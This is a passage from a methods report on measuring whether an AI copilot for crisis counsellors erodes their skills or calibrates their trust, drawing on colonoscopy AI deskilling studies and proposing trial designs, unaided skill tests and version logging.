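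The patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, some of which would have happened anyway if the initial rate was partly luck.

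Most of these doubts arise because the study had no comparison group. If similar centres without the software had also recorded their results, a fall caused by workload or season would probably have appeared there too. Budzyń and two colleagues later called the work hypothesis-generating, in a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Beginners and experienced staff

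Later studies have not confirmed the Polish result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 examinations, half of them done with AI. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, while the others stayed about the same. The team included some of the software's developers, and the study had no beginners, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

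Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied seven less experienced and six experienced doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
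| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but there is no clear sign that they learned anything from it. They seem to have kept half of their gain, but some of the doctors who found the fewest polyps did hardly any examinations in the last period, which raised the group's figure. When the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (3% higher, with an interval from 21% lower to 34% higher). That estimate does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last period and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly.

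That is less reassuring for the beginners. Their last period came an average of 17 months after their first, and people at that stage would normally improve with practice. If they did not improve, the AI may have held them back, but it is impossible to tell without a comparison group of beginners who never had the AI.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each did after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The paper treats the 6,000 patients as independent, even though there were only three doctors in each group. If the correlation between patients of the same doctor were only 0.01, the 95% interval for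 the difference would run from about three percentage points worse to 13 points better for the doctors trained with AI.

The Polish and Norwegian studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the AI. Similarly, a counsellor who expects help might be less attentive on the first night without a copilot but back to normal two weeks later.

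None of this shows what will happen to counsellors, because finding a polyp is a visual search, while a counsellor has to decide what to ask and how to word it. But the studies show why a service should randomise beginners and experienced staff separately and report their results separately. The question is whether beginners develop new skills and whether experienced staff keep the ones they have. If beginners gain five points and an equal number of experienced counsellors lose five, the average change will again be zero.

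### A test of unaided skill

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. A counselling service could do both.

Live chats without the copilot are the most realistic test. If the trial already switches the copilot off at random for some chats, supervisors can score a sample of these every month, along with chats by counsellors who never have it. The supervisors should not know which group a counsellor belongs to. To follow the trend, they could keep a running total, as Okumura and colleagues did in a more elaborate form. If competent counsellors explore 70% of hints about suicide, each hint explored adds 0.3 and each hint missed subtracts 0.7. The total stays near zero if a team keeps to that standard, but falls by about ten over 100 hints if the team slips to 60%.

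Simulated clients allow a service to give every counsellor the same difficult cases. The service should test all counsellors before it introduces the copilot, and again after three, six and 12 months. Each session needs new characters, because counsellors will remember the old ones. The order of the characters should vary between counsellors, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a harder character for a loss of skill.

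The comparison group has to take the same tests. Suppose counsellors with the copilot explore 60% of hints at the start and 58% after six months, while those without it improve from 60% to 65% through experience and practice on the tests. A before-and-after study of the copilot group would show a loss of two percentage points, although the copilot had lowered their result by seven compared with working without it.

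A test with ten hints is too short to measure one person's skill precisely. A counsellor who normally explores 70% of hints will score anywhere from four to ten on most occasions. The average across 50 counsellors is much more reliable, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The service should therefore use the results to judge the copilot and promise not to use them in staff appraisals. That promise would also make counsellors more willing to take part.

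Testing some counsellors again after two weeks without the copilot would help show whether they had lost a skill or only the habit of using it. Regular practice without the copilot may prevent the loss, so if everyone in the trial works one shift a month unaided, the result applies only to services that do the same.

### When trust drifts

How often counsellors send the copilot's drafts is easy to track weekly, but it does not show whether their trust is justified. Suppose that in month one, 80 of every 100 drafts are sound, and counsellors send 60 of these and eight of the 20 faulty ones. By month six, 95 are sound, and they send 81 of these and three of the five faulty ones. They now send 84 drafts instead of 68, but would have sent only about 73 if they were still as selective as in month one. Fewer faulty drafts reach help-seekers because the copilot produces fewer, yet the share of faulty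 drafts that counsellors send has risen from 40% to 60%. If the copilot got worse again and 20 of every 100 drafts were faulty, counsellors who still sent 60% of them would send 12 instead of the original eight.

To detect this, supervisors have to judge a random sample of drafts every month. When faulty drafts become too rare for a reliable estimate, the planted mistakes in simulated shifts can provide the missing data. Trust may also drop suddenly after a memorable error, so the service should record the dates of serious incidents and check whether counsellors began to reject sound drafts afterwards.

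Reliance may change even within a day. *Computer-aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports on 1,700 examinations in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day and 39.9% of the later ones. Without AI, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated alerts, though they did not observe fatigue directly. A copilot study should sample the end of shifts as well as the beginning, because otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of a rota change for a change in trust.

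### When the developer changes the model

If the developer replaces the copilot's model in month four, comparing the months before the copilot was introduced with the six months after combines the effects of two tools, and the result may not describe either one. Even a randomised trial then estimates an average of the two versions' effects.

The log should store the copilot's version with every draft, including the model, the developer's instructions, any collection of past cases it searches, its safety filters and the screen layout. A small change to the instructions, such as telling the copilot to ask fewer questions, could affect counsellors more than a new model would. Pedersen and colleagues name the device and software version they tested, and copilot studies should report at least that much.

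When a service updates its copilot during a study, comparing results before and after the update cannot separate the effect of the new version from changes in the counsellors. For example, counsellors might catch 60% of the copilot's mistakes in months one to three and 45% in months four to six, after an update. They may have become less careful, or the new version's mistakes may be harder to notice. If a randomly chosen group keeps the old version and catches 55% in the later months, about five points of the fall are due to time and ten to the new version. The service can make this comparison only if the old version is still safe to use. It should not withhold an update that corrects a wrong emergency number.

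The service can also run the same 500 stored messages through each version of the tool and have supervisors check, for example, whether the new version asks about suicide less often.

The software used to measure skill can also change during a study. CARE's simulated clients run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a service that builds its tests on an outside company's model may not have access to the same model a year later. If a new model made the simulated clients more talkative, every counsellor would look better. The comparison group protects against this because its members talk to the same simulated clients. If a language model scores the chats, the service should keep all the transcripts and score the old and new ones together with one version of the model.
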